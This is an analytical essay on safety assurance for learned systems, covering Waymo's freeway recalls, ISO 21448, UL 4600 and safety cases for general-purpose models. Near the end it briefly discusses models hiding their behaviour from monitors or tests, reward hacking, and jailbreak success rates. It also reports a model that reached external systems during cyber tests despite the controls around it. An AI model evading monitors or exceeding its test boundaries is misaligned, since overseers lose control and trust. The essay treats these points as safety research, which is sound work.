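Checks on declared limits depend most on an explicit boundary, because a monitor can compare a measurement, such as height, only with a limit that someone has set. Where no boundary exists, engineers can derive a proposed one using methods that learn from familiar inputs or simulated runs. Familiar inputs, like operational records, show only where there were data, while simulated runs can also show where the system failed.

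A proof requires an exactly defined set of inputs, and in simple cases, trying to prove a property can help engineers find one. If the property fails for a collision-avoidance network over a wide range of speeds, the verification tool may return a counterexample, and engineers can narrow the range until the proof succeeds. For an image classifier, the same process would produce tiny regions around individual pictures, which a vertiport operator could not turn into a rule.

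When nobody can describe the inputs a component handles well, a guard is the best option, provided that engineers can define the unsafe outcome, measure how close the system is to it and still have time to prevent it. A drone's geofence meets all three conditions, whichever network is flying the drone. A guard against landing on people meets them only with a setup such as a fenced landing pad with a switch on the gate, and the operator then has to define the fence's boundary.

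## The objection that the real world cannot be enumerated

Monitors, guards and proofs require someone to specify in advance which conditions are acceptable or which outcomes are unsafe. Critics of explicit boundaries argue that nobody can do this completely for a busy street, and that insisting on it would rule out machine learning for the tasks that need it most.

Engineers write ordinary code where they can state exactly what a component should do, such as keep a reactor below a set temperature. They train a network to find pedestrians because nobody has written a rule that covers a person in a wheelchair, a person carrying a ladder and a child in a dinosaur costume. A regulator who insists on a complete list of conditions would therefore approve learned components only for tasks that ordinary code could do.

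Arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose engineers describe a street scene by ten conditions, such as light, rain and traffic density, and give each condition five possible values. That makes 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At ten seconds per simulation, a hundred computers could run them all in 11 days. With 20 conditions there are about 95 trillion combinations, and the same computers would need about 300,000 years. Real scenes also change over time, and the list will omit conditions that nobody thought of.

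The National Academies report describes open worlds, where a system will meet new kinds of objects, such as a new type of vehicle, even while it stays inside its operating domain. The report adds that training data will always be an incomplete specification, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan.

### The comparison with human drivers

The critics argue that society should judge machines as it judges people, by how they drive. Governments license human drivers without a written operating boundary. A candidate takes a short test on ordinary streets, and the examiner doesn't check how they would respond to a mattress on a motorway. Someone who learned to drive in Florida may legally drive in their first snowstorm.

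Driving licences restrict the class of vehicle, may require glasses, and in many US states bar new teenage drivers from the road late at night. But these limits are far looser than an operational design domain (ODD), and the comparison is a fair challenge to the view that safe driving requires a full description of the road.

The comparison with human drivers is weaker as an argument for licensing a network on the same test. An examiner can assume that a human candidate has learned a great deal outside the car, such as that a mattress is soft and that a police officer's raised hand means stop. A network could pass the test without any of that knowledge. A century of road records also shows how people who pass such tests go on to drive. Finally, human mistakes are more independent of one another, whereas every car that runs the same software can misread the same detour.

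### Describing a set without listing its members

Engineers who defend boundaries reply that they can define one without listing every combination of conditions inside it. They can describe a range by its two ends, so ten lines of text can cover all 9,765,625 combinations. If snow is one of the five values for weather, the words "no snow" exclude 1,953,125 of them. Where engineers can rank conditions by severity, they can also use one worst case to represent the milder ones, as in a nuclear design basis.

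The number of combinations is therefore a problem for testing more than for writing the boundary. Testers can reduce it by requiring only that every pair of values occur together in at least one test. Ten conditions with five values each form 45 pairs of conditions, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these, so testers need at least 25 tests, and a few dozen are enough with a good design. Such a suite would include grey clothing on grey concrete if both were on the list, but it could miss a failure that happens only when the sky is also overcast.

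Testers then have to assume that the component behaves sensibly between the cases they tried. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, proposes a way to check this for a learned function f. For two neighbouring training examples, x₁ and x₂, engineers find the largest gap between the network's output and a straight line drawn between its outputs at the two examples:

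max over α of | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |, for α from 0 to 1

If a network estimates a safe following distance of 30 metres at one speed and 34 metres at a slightly higher one, a straight line between the two estimates gives 32 metres at the midpoint. If the network's output there were 10 metres, it would differ from the line by 22 metres, and engineers would collect more data around that speed. Dietterich cautions that existing methods for calculating this gap may not scale to large problems. The check also seems better suited to measurements than to photographs, because the midpoint between two photographs is a blend of the two, which a car's camera would not normally record.

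This reply answers the objection about numbers, but it doesn't help with a parameter that nobody listed, such as air temperature in the takeoff example. Two standards for automated driving therefore deal with unknown situations separately.

### How ISO 21448 sorts scenarios

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. In an invented example, a working camera and network fail to recognise an overturned lorry. The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

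| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cyclist in daylight, whom the car avoids | A cyclist at dusk, whom the car detects too late |
| Unknown | An unusual trailer that nobody has tested, which the car would avoid | An unusual trailer that nobody has tested, which the car would hit |

Engineers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use. For instance, they could fit a better camera or stop the service at dusk. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, varied simulations and road driving. When they find one, they can reduce its risk in the same ways.

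ISO 21448 requires developers to argue before release that the risk from hazardous scenarios they haven't found is acceptably low, typically by setting a target such as a number of hours without hazardous behaviour. It doesn't require them to find every such scenario, so it accepts the premise that nobody can enumerate the world, but it still makes them responsible for the scenarios they miss. The statistical limits on failure-free testing also apply to the developers' argument.

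### How UL 4600 handles surprises

UL 4600, a US standard for driverless products first published in 2020, requires developers to write a safety case but sets no minimum number of test miles. Before release, developers must work through long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and either address each relevant item or justify leaving it out. The lists can remind a team to consider road works or flooding, but they can't include everything.

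To catch surprises after release, developers track safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars enter a closed lane less than once in 10 million freeway miles. If they do so five times in that distance, the claim is probably false, and the company has to find the flaw in its argument and revise the safety case, even if nobody was hurt.

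An indicator works only if someone notices the event. A car that fails to recognise a closed lane may record the drive as uneventful, so the company would need another source, such as reports from the police or road crews.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers can estimate how often they will meet something new without listing the possibilities. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If a log contains n encounters, and n₁ types appear in it exactly once, then

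probability that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ n₁/n

If an encounter's type appears nowhere else in the log, that type would have been new to someone who had seen only the other encounters. This is true of n₁ of the n encounters, so n₁/n is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type.

Suppose a fleet logs a million encounters with objects on the road, and 200 types of object, such as a sofa or an ostrich, each appear only once. The chance that the next object is of a new type is about 200/1,000,000, or 0.02%. At 50,000 encounters a day, the fleet would meet about ten new types a day.

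This estimate is one of the best answers to the claim that engineers can say nothing about situations they haven't listed. But it relies on the next encounter coming from the same mix as the log, so it may be far too low when the fleet moves to another city or a new kind of scooter goes on sale. It also depends on how finely engineers divide the types, since an ostrich isn't a new type if all animals are logged as "animal".

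The log may also miss new objects. The National Academies report explains that networks learn only the features they need for their training task. If a new object differs from familiar ones in other features, the network may represent it as familiar and raise no alarm. If a network labeled the sofa as a car, the log would record another car and the estimate would be slightly too low.

### The heavy tail

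Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that finding and fixing surprises may barely improve safety. Surprises may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many extremely rare types together make up much of the risk. Koopman's talks compare two hypothetical cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. Each car drives a billion test miles, and engineers fix every problem they see.

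| | Car with few kinds of surprise | Car with many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between two surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Average sightings of each kind during the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds that engineers find | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the repairs | Extremely long | 1.01 million miles |

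The car with 100,000 kinds of surprise is hardly any safer after a billion miles and about 1,000 successful repairs.

Engineers can use the Good-Turing rule to tell these two cars apart. They would expect almost no kind of surprise to appear exactly once for the car with 100 kinds, but about 990 kinds to do so for the other car. The rule then predicts that the second car will meet 990 new surprises per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which is the true remaining rate. A heavy tail therefore doesn't invalidate the estimate.

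A small estimate can persist for a long time, so it doesn't show that the search is nearly over. For the car with many kinds of surprise, another billion miles would lower the predicted rate only from 0.99 to 0.98 per million miles. The 0.02% in the fleet's log could fall just as slowly. The rule also ignores severity, so a new kind of plastic bag counts as much as a new way for a crane to block the road.

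Designers can reduce the harm from rare events without identifying each one. The National Academies report recommends that a vehicle hedge when uncertain. If it can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and get a better look, perhaps with brighter headlights, and keep well away from any unfamiliar object that seems able to move. A car that does this may handle the sofa and the ostrich equally well. It would still need another way to handle surprises that involve no strange object, such as an ordinary lane that a road crew has closed.

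### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs the largest test of the open-world argument for which detailed crash data are available. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
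|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The Waymo figures come from federally required crash reports and include crashes that other drivers caused. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Analysts gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. They also corrected for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The airbag comparison, which uses no such correction, also shows an 82% reduction.

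The benchmark averages all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, so the results don't show that the cars drive better than an alert, sober person. It also doesn't adjust for time of day. But the differences are too large for these problems to explain easily, and they are consistent with independent work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

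The causes of the crashes matter as well as their number. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes were almost always overly cautious ones, such as stopping in a bad place.

Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. At the death rate used in *Driving to Safety*, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would only just count as evidence of a lower rate. At least one fatal crash has involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding SUV in San Francisco hit cars waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person, according to Understanding AI's *After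 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

No one could have listed everything these cars would meet in 271 million miles, so the record is strong evidence against the idea that safe operation requires a complete list. But the record comes from a service with a boundary, in five areas with little or no snow, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them to compare. A regulator can't use the 82% figure to judge how safely the cars drive on a freeway or in a Chicago winter.

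### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that its engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said at the launch that construction and law enforcement activity can be different on freeways. Waymo's cars later had trouble with both construction and law enforcement activity.

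In April 2026 Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times, five of them on one day, and on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of closed lanes (The Washington Times, 2026). The company paused freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The US road safety regulator's recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

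Freeway rides resumed in July. Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 5 three cars entered one construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on November 11. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

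On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and one concerning intersections where officers direct traffic by hand. As of November 30, the recalls appeared to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The open-world argument explains only part of this. Every closure has its own arrangement of cones, signs and trucks, and nobody could list every arrangement. But Waymo had recognised "temporary lane closures" as a single class of situation before the launch, and by April it knew that its cars could handle them badly. In ISO 21448's terms, this was a known hazardous scenario that the company had not brought under control.

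Setting a boundary didn't solve the problem either, at least at first. On November 6, Waymo narrowed its operating conditions to keep cars away from freeway closures. Three days later, three cars drove through lanes closed off with cones, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). A rule against entering closed lanes works only if the car, or someone directing it, knows which lanes are closed. Crews can put out cones after the last map update, and a car that reliably recognised them would have had less need for the rule.

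Waymo has since kept its cars off freeways, a limit that software can check against a map. After its cars drove into flooded streets, it similarly tightened weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA. Even a limit on a map can fail. Understanding AI describes how a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo without freeway approval onto US 101. The car couldn't continue and stopped in a lane with no shoulder. An SUV that swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Stopping is often reasonable on a quiet street, but here it created a new hazard.

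The number of cars involved also matters when comparing Waymos with human drivers. On three days, at least three Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes. Such clusters would be expected when cars share software, but a crash rate per million miles does not show them.

None of this showed up beforehand in crash statistics. Waymo says that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents since October caused a collision or injury, but 11 is a small sample. If each entry had a 20% chance of a collision, 11 in a row without one would happen about 9% of the time. California acted without waiting for an injury because the cars had entered areas where people were working.

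### Safety through detection and redesign

Dietterich argues that conventional safety engineering can manage known hazards, but that developers should treat warnings of unforeseen ones as central to safety. On this view, developers should count anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new way of failing before it causes harm.

Some near misses are easy to define. If engineers require a car to stay 2 metres from pedestrians and cyclists, its sensors can record each time it gets closer, as well as any extreme braking or steering. Other near misses depend on what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In Dietterich's example, a pedestrian sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. The car records no problem because it stayed 2 metres away, but it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. Detecting such cases requires a causal model of what would have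 happened without the jump. Dietterich says AI still needs methods for this.

The closed lanes fit this description. A car that drives between the cones at a proper distance from everything around it may never come close to a person. Someone would notice the danger only by asking what would have happened if a worker had been in the lane.

Dietterich also borrows an idea from the safety researcher David Woods, who calls a system resilient if it is "poised to adapt". Engineers who optimise a design for cost and weight tend to leave it robust against the hazards they know and fragile against others. They should therefore keep the design process "on standby", so that they can return to it and make different choices when a new hazard appears. According to the National Academies report, if cars meet a new type of vehicle, the developer has to collect training and test data for it, retrain the perception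 system and change how the car plans its path.

Dietterich also counts the operator's staff, regulators and elected officials as part of the control system. On this view, budget cuts can disturb safety as much as strange objects on the road can. California's department acted as part of this system when it stopped the freeway service, but only after the company's own correction in July had failed.

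### Whether learning in operation is assurance

Assurance requires evidence that others can check, and there is no evidence from operation before the first release. A promise to learn from surprises does not help a regulator predict how the car will behave the first time it encounters one. The National Academies report adds that some assumptions behind novelty detectors cannot be checked before deployment, because nobody can know whether the unfamiliar examples used in testing resemble those that will turn up later.

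A developer could try to measure how dangerous new types of object are. Suppose 0.02% of encounters involve a new type, and the developer wants to claim that its cars injure someone in fewer than one in 10,000 of those cases. By the 3/n rule, the fleet would have to meet 30,000 new types without an injury, which would take about 150 million encounters. The claim would also depend on future new types being no more dangerous than past ones.

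Other claims about learning can be tested beforehand. A company could claim that within 24 hours after one of its cars first enters a closed lane, its entire fleet will avoid roads of that type until engineers have a verified repair. It could show this by staging a closure on a test track and timing the response. By comparison, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times over about six weeks in October and November before freeway rides stopped. A regulator could reasonably have asked for a shorter time limit as a condition of the July restart.

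Small early releases, as in confidence bootstrapping, also help. Waymo judges whether a release is safe enough in a safety case before each release. It uses crash data afterwards to check whether that process works, and doesn't present its crash record as proof that a release is safe enough. This division is sensible, but it means that the evidence available before deployment must be sufficient by itself.

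Each repair also needs evidence that it works. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and updated their software because the cars had passed stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

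## General-purpose models with no stated use

A robotaxi may encounter objects that nobody listed, but engineers know what its job is. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether a customer will use it to write birthday poems, plan a ship's route or answer questions about chest pain. Engineers can't begin by describing the operating conditions of such a model, because nobody has specified its use.

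### Khlaaf's argument

Khlaaf argues that engineers have to choose a use for a general-purpose model before they can evaluate its safety. The argument has four premises:

1. A system is safe if it does not harm people, the environment or valuable assets.
2. Engineers assess safety by looking for hazards and combining the probability of each with its severity.
3. The hazards and their severity depend on what people use the system for.
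4. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to work through the hazards of them all.

Khlaaf concludes that engineers need a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

The first two premises are ordinary safety engineering, and an example illustrates the third. If a model writes "10 mg" instead of "1 mg" in a crime novel, the mistake hurts nobody, but in a hospital the same mistake could lead a nurse to give a patient ten times the right dose.

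The fourth premise is about quantity. Khlaaf calls the evaluation "intractable" because of the "sheer number of applications". This is weaker than claiming that the hazards are infinite or that evaluation is impossible in principle. A shortcut that covers many uses at once might still be possible, and developers have looked for one.

Khlaaf's comparison with aircraft certification, which has no procedure for a generic vehicle, supports the third premise. But Khlaaf also considers it unproductive to assume that someone must first evaluate a model for every conceivable task, so a regulator could assess one use now and leave the rest.

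Aviation regulators certify engines separately from airplanes, and one type of engine can power several types of airplane. They can do this because the engine's manufacturer states its thrust, temperature limits and fuel, and those limits hold whichever airplane uses the engine. A component can therefore have many uses and still have operating boundaries. The developer of a general-purpose model would similarly need to find limits that hold across the model's uses.

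### Safety and alignment

AI researchers often use "safety" to mean alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement, because it describes what people want the system to do. Safety engineers also look for harm that can follow when a system does exactly what its designers wanted.

Suppose a home assistant locks every door at night, as its owners asked. It has met its requirement, but if the house catches fire, the family may be unable to get out. Engineers would find this hazard by asking what could go wrong with locked doors, and add a safety requirement that the locks open when a smoke alarm sounds.

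Khlaaf concludes that alignment is not enough for safety and that nobody should treat it as part of safety. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second seems too strong. A model that hid its actions from its monitors could defeat the protection in a hospital, a bank and a power station, so a safety engineer at any of them would want to know about this behaviour.

### A taxonomy for finding hazards

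Khlaaf adapts the operational design domain (ODD) used in automated driving to make assessments of particular uses more systematic. The adapted ODD has five categories, and assessors fill in a field for each whenever they record a hazard. One example is a skin cancer classifier whose training data don't properly represent some groups of patients.

| Category | What it covers | Entry for the classifier |
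|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as law, finance or health | Human health |
| Users and agents | People who use the system, oversee it, label its data or appear in the data | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system where the problem arises, such as a sensor, the data or the interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, religion and similar attributes | Race |
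| Assets | What an organisation has to protect, such as money, data or equipment | Data |

In this example, the classifier may misclassify a cancer as a harmless mark on a patient who isn't white. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, the second-highest of four severity levels and the second-highest of five frequency levels.

The basic taxonomy has 17 domains, 8 kinds of user or agent, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset. Assessors who considered every combination would face

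17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 108,528 combinations

and choosing a single domain would leave 6,384. Assessors could dismiss many of these quickly, but a domain such as "human health" also contains uses as different as booking appointments and choosing a dose.

The taxonomy is better at finding hazards than at setting limits. Nobody can follow "human health, end user" the way a driver can follow "only in daylight, below 25 miles per hour", so someone still has to decide which patients and which decisions the system may handle. The ratings also require a probability for each hazard, such as the B in 2B. That probability is a judgment, because Khlaaf leaves the methods for estimating it to future research.

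### How far the critics go

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a stronger case than Khlaaf made in 2023. They write that the safety of AI systems "cannot be effectively evaluated in the abstract", and they accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established terms with vaguer ones. They accept that systematic evaluations of what a model can do may be constructive, but deny that these identify hazards in the engineering sense.

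Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military and other critical systems, for which they want society to decide how much risk is tolerable before anyone writes a safety case. They take this idea from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose a person to an annual risk of death no higher than about 1 in 10,000, similar to the accepted risks of everyday life. He thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide which are acceptable.

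Bloomfield and Rushby write that discussing safety "only makes sense in conjunction with an environment". Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, find that assuring a model without a context conflicts with long-established safety principles, but they still include general-purpose models in their own method. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, objects more to these models' reliability than to their missing boundaries, arguing that they fall short of the standard for safety-critical uses because they don't guarantee accurate and consistent performance.

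None of these goes as far as claiming that an unbounded statement about AI isn't engineering at all. Bloomfield and Rushby come closest, but their point applies to the word "safe". A test could disprove a developer's claim that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, even though that claim doesn't establish that the model is safe in a hospital.

### What the application builder inherits

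Bloomfield and Rushby leave the first five of their eight engineering steps to whoever builds the application, but the next two, specification and verification, depend on knowing how the model works. Suppose a hospital builds an advice service on a rented model. Its staff can describe the patients and the hazards, but only the model's developer, who has never seen the hospital, can inspect the model, so neither can complete the argument alone.

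Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask which general claims about a model would help application builders most. They compare the general quality of software with the quality of the metal in a component, which engineers expect to be high whatever the component is for. A steel supplier can certify a beam's strength without knowing which bridge it will go into. The bridge's designer needs that certificate, although it doesn't make the bridge safe.

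A certificate like this is hard to produce even for simple machines. Car makers' standards let suppliers analyse a "safety element out of context", a part whose vehicle they don't yet know. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a flat electric motor on which one of them advised. A car might have a motor at every wheel, one at each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors only at the back. Covering all the arrangements was more complicated than analysing one actual design. A language model can be used in far more arrangements than a motor.

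McDermid and colleagues suggest that model developers could pass on a list of the ways their models tend to go wrong. Engineers already use such lists in hazard and operability studies, where they examine a design using prompts such as "omission", "too much" and "other than". For a model that plans voyages, "omission" might mean a route that ignores a sandbank, and "other than" might mean a tide table for the wrong port.

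The list for general-purpose models would include broader tendencies, such as distribution shift and reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its task is scored. Application builders would have to work out what these tendencies mean in their own setting. A car company, for instance, would ask whether differences between French and German road signs could lead its cars to choose an unsafe path. McDermid and colleagues present this as a research proposal, and applying the list to each setting is likely to be the difficult part.

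### Generative AI in nuclear licensing

A model may not suit its stated use. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) examines proposals by Microsoft, Westinghouse and others to use language models for the documents nuclear plants need to get a licence. Lloyd's Register, which is working with Microsoft, expects the models to analyse past licensing data so engineers can draft new documents faster.

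Guerra and Khlaaf reply that licensing is meant to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, not to produce documents. The documents record how those people came to understand the risks. British nuclear regulators require operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards". A model could assemble a convincing application from old ones without anyone at the company having worked through the hazards.

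In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks a model to describe an image from a plant's renewal application and then make a similar table for a project in Pennsylvania. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that anyone qualified to work on nuclear licensing should already be able to read such material.

They also doubt that human review would catch the errors, because people tend to trust automated output too readily. This could cancel out the benefit of a more accurate model. Suppose engineers write a document with 10 serious errors and reviewers catch 90% of them, leaving 1. A model then writes the same document with only 4 errors, but the reviewers trust it and catch only half, leaving 2.

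Nobody seems to know how large this effect is for safety arguments. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2025 literature review by the NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman, who found no study of how automation changes people's performance when they supervise this kind of work. Graydon and Lehman also found no study comparing the costs of different ways to produce or assess the arguments. Those gaps count against promises of faster licensing, but they don't show that the tools would slow it down.

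Some of the other evidence in *Fission for Algorithms* is a poor guide to current models, which are much more capable. It includes findings that models from 2024 answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and that AI tools made some programmers 19% slower.

The argument about understanding doesn't depend on error rates, because even a perfect draft could leave a plant with managers who don't know why the plant is safe. The argument applies less to document search. An engineer who asks a model to find every past document about a certain type of valve still has to do the reasoning. Under Khlaaf's own rule of one assessment per use, searching old documents and writing a safety argument should get separate assessments.

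### Work on the model and work on its use

McDermid and colleagues call work on the model itself "upstream" safety and work on a particular application "downstream" safety. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Someone who tested the robot without knowing where it would work could miss both needs.

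| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | What the model is able to do | What could go wrong in this setting |
| Typical harms | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of human control | Mostly physical injury and damage |
| Typical evidence | Benchmarks and red teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour | Hazard analysis and verification, brought together in a safety case |
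| Typical controls | Further training, filters on inputs and outputs | Backup systems, guards, high-quality components, human procedures |

The two groups also work with very different failure rates. Downstream engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million operations. Upstream evaluators report that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, succeed tens of per cent of the time. McDermid and colleagues observe that even this might be acceptable, depending on the use. A 20% success rate would matter much more in a public chatbot that can explain how to make explosives than in a tool that accepts only a date and a part number.

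Bloomfield and Rushby are more critical of upstream controls. In the company and government frameworks they examined, the usual remedy for a weak model was to adjust the same model. They compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse and would prefer a separate guard.

Habli and colleagues try to join upstream and downstream work in one safety case. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) has four linked parts:

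- The ethics argument asks whether the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed.
- The system argument covers the whole system in its setting, including what happens when it leaves its operating boundary.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model covers its training data, testing and safety requirements.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers dangerous capabilities and the measures against them.

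A hospital that adapted a general-purpose model for diagnosis would make the third argument about the adapted version and could link that argument to the fourth.

Their example of a treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why the parts need to be linked. A learned model recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Because sudden changes in dose can be dangerous, the team counted changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Clinicians had made changes that large in 3% of cases, while the model recommended them in 35%. The team then added the relative change in dose to the model's inputs and penalised large changes during training. The revised model recommended changes above the threshold in 8% of the same cases.

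The sepsis model had a single purpose, and the team could write the penalty only because someone knew that sudden changes harm patients. A developer of a general-purpose model who knew nothing about its use would have no reason to add such a penalty.

Habli and colleagues suggest assuring general-purpose models in two stages. Before anyone has chosen a use, developers should establish with high confidence that a model doesn't hide its behaviour during tests or undermine oversight, without calling it safe or unsafe. Engineers should then assess safety as soon as they know the use. This answers Khlaaf well, because it accepts that hazards depend on use and still gives developers something to demonstrate. But the BIG argument is a template, and Habli and colleagues say it urgently needs case studies. They also acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way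 of regulating, even in older industries.

### Limiting what a model can do

Many developers have bypassed the fourth premise by setting a limit on the worst harm a model could cause. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it can't do so in any of its uses, so nobody has to list them.

Google DeepMind's framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, defined "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability needed safeguards during development, even if OpenAI had no plans to deploy it. The EU's AI Act similarly has a category that doesn't depend on any particular use, "general-purpose models with systemic risk", which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance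 Framework* covers.

Relying on a limit on capability resembles using a nuclear design basis, in which one severe event represents many milder ones, but preventing the most severe harms from a general-purpose model doesn't prevent the milder ones. A model that is too weak to help with a weapon can still write a dose as "10 mg" instead of "1 mg", and a weaker model may make that mistake more often. A limit on capability therefore covers only the harms that require that capability, not ordinary errors.

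A dangerous capability is only one of the causes of harm. Habli and colleagues point out that a person who gets information about a weapon from a model still needs the intention and resources to use it. Even an argument about capabilities therefore has to include some assumptions about the world.

### A capability-based safety case

In 2024 Clymer and colleagues proposed a structure for safety cases about advanced AI, which Habli and colleagues have redrawn in the notation that safety engineers use. Its top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. The developer goes through the capabilities one at a time and supports the claim with one or more of four arguments. For cyberattacks, they might look like this:

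1. *Inability.* The model can't carry out a serious attack in any realistic setting. Skilled testers have tried to make it do so, including by training it further, and have failed.
2. *Control.* The model could carry out an attack, but filters, monitors and restrictions on access would prevent it.
3. *Trustworthiness.* The model could get past those measures, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
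4. *Deference.* An AI adviser at least as credible as human decision-makers judges that the model doesn't pose a catastrophic risk.

As models become more capable, developers lose the first argument and have to rely on the later ones.

This safety case is bounded by the severity of harm and the period of deployment rather than by how the model is used. It covers only catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues define as devastation on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. An accident that killed 50 people would not contradict the top claim, so the case doesn't show that the model is safe in the everyday sense.

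McDermid and colleagues doubt the first and last arguments most. They question how strong a claim of inability can be when nobody fully understands the model. They also warn that an AI adviser trained on the same data could share the model's weaknesses, so both could fail together. Their comparison of deference to the halting problem is less persuasive. No program can determine for every possible program whether it will stop, but people can often show that a particular program will, and an adviser only has to be right about one model.

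Recent events have weakened the argument from inability. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. In August 2026 the company tightened its controls, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules. A developer can hardly claim that such a model is unable to carry out attacks. The developer has to rely on control instead, and here the controls did not stop the model from reaching systems outside the test.

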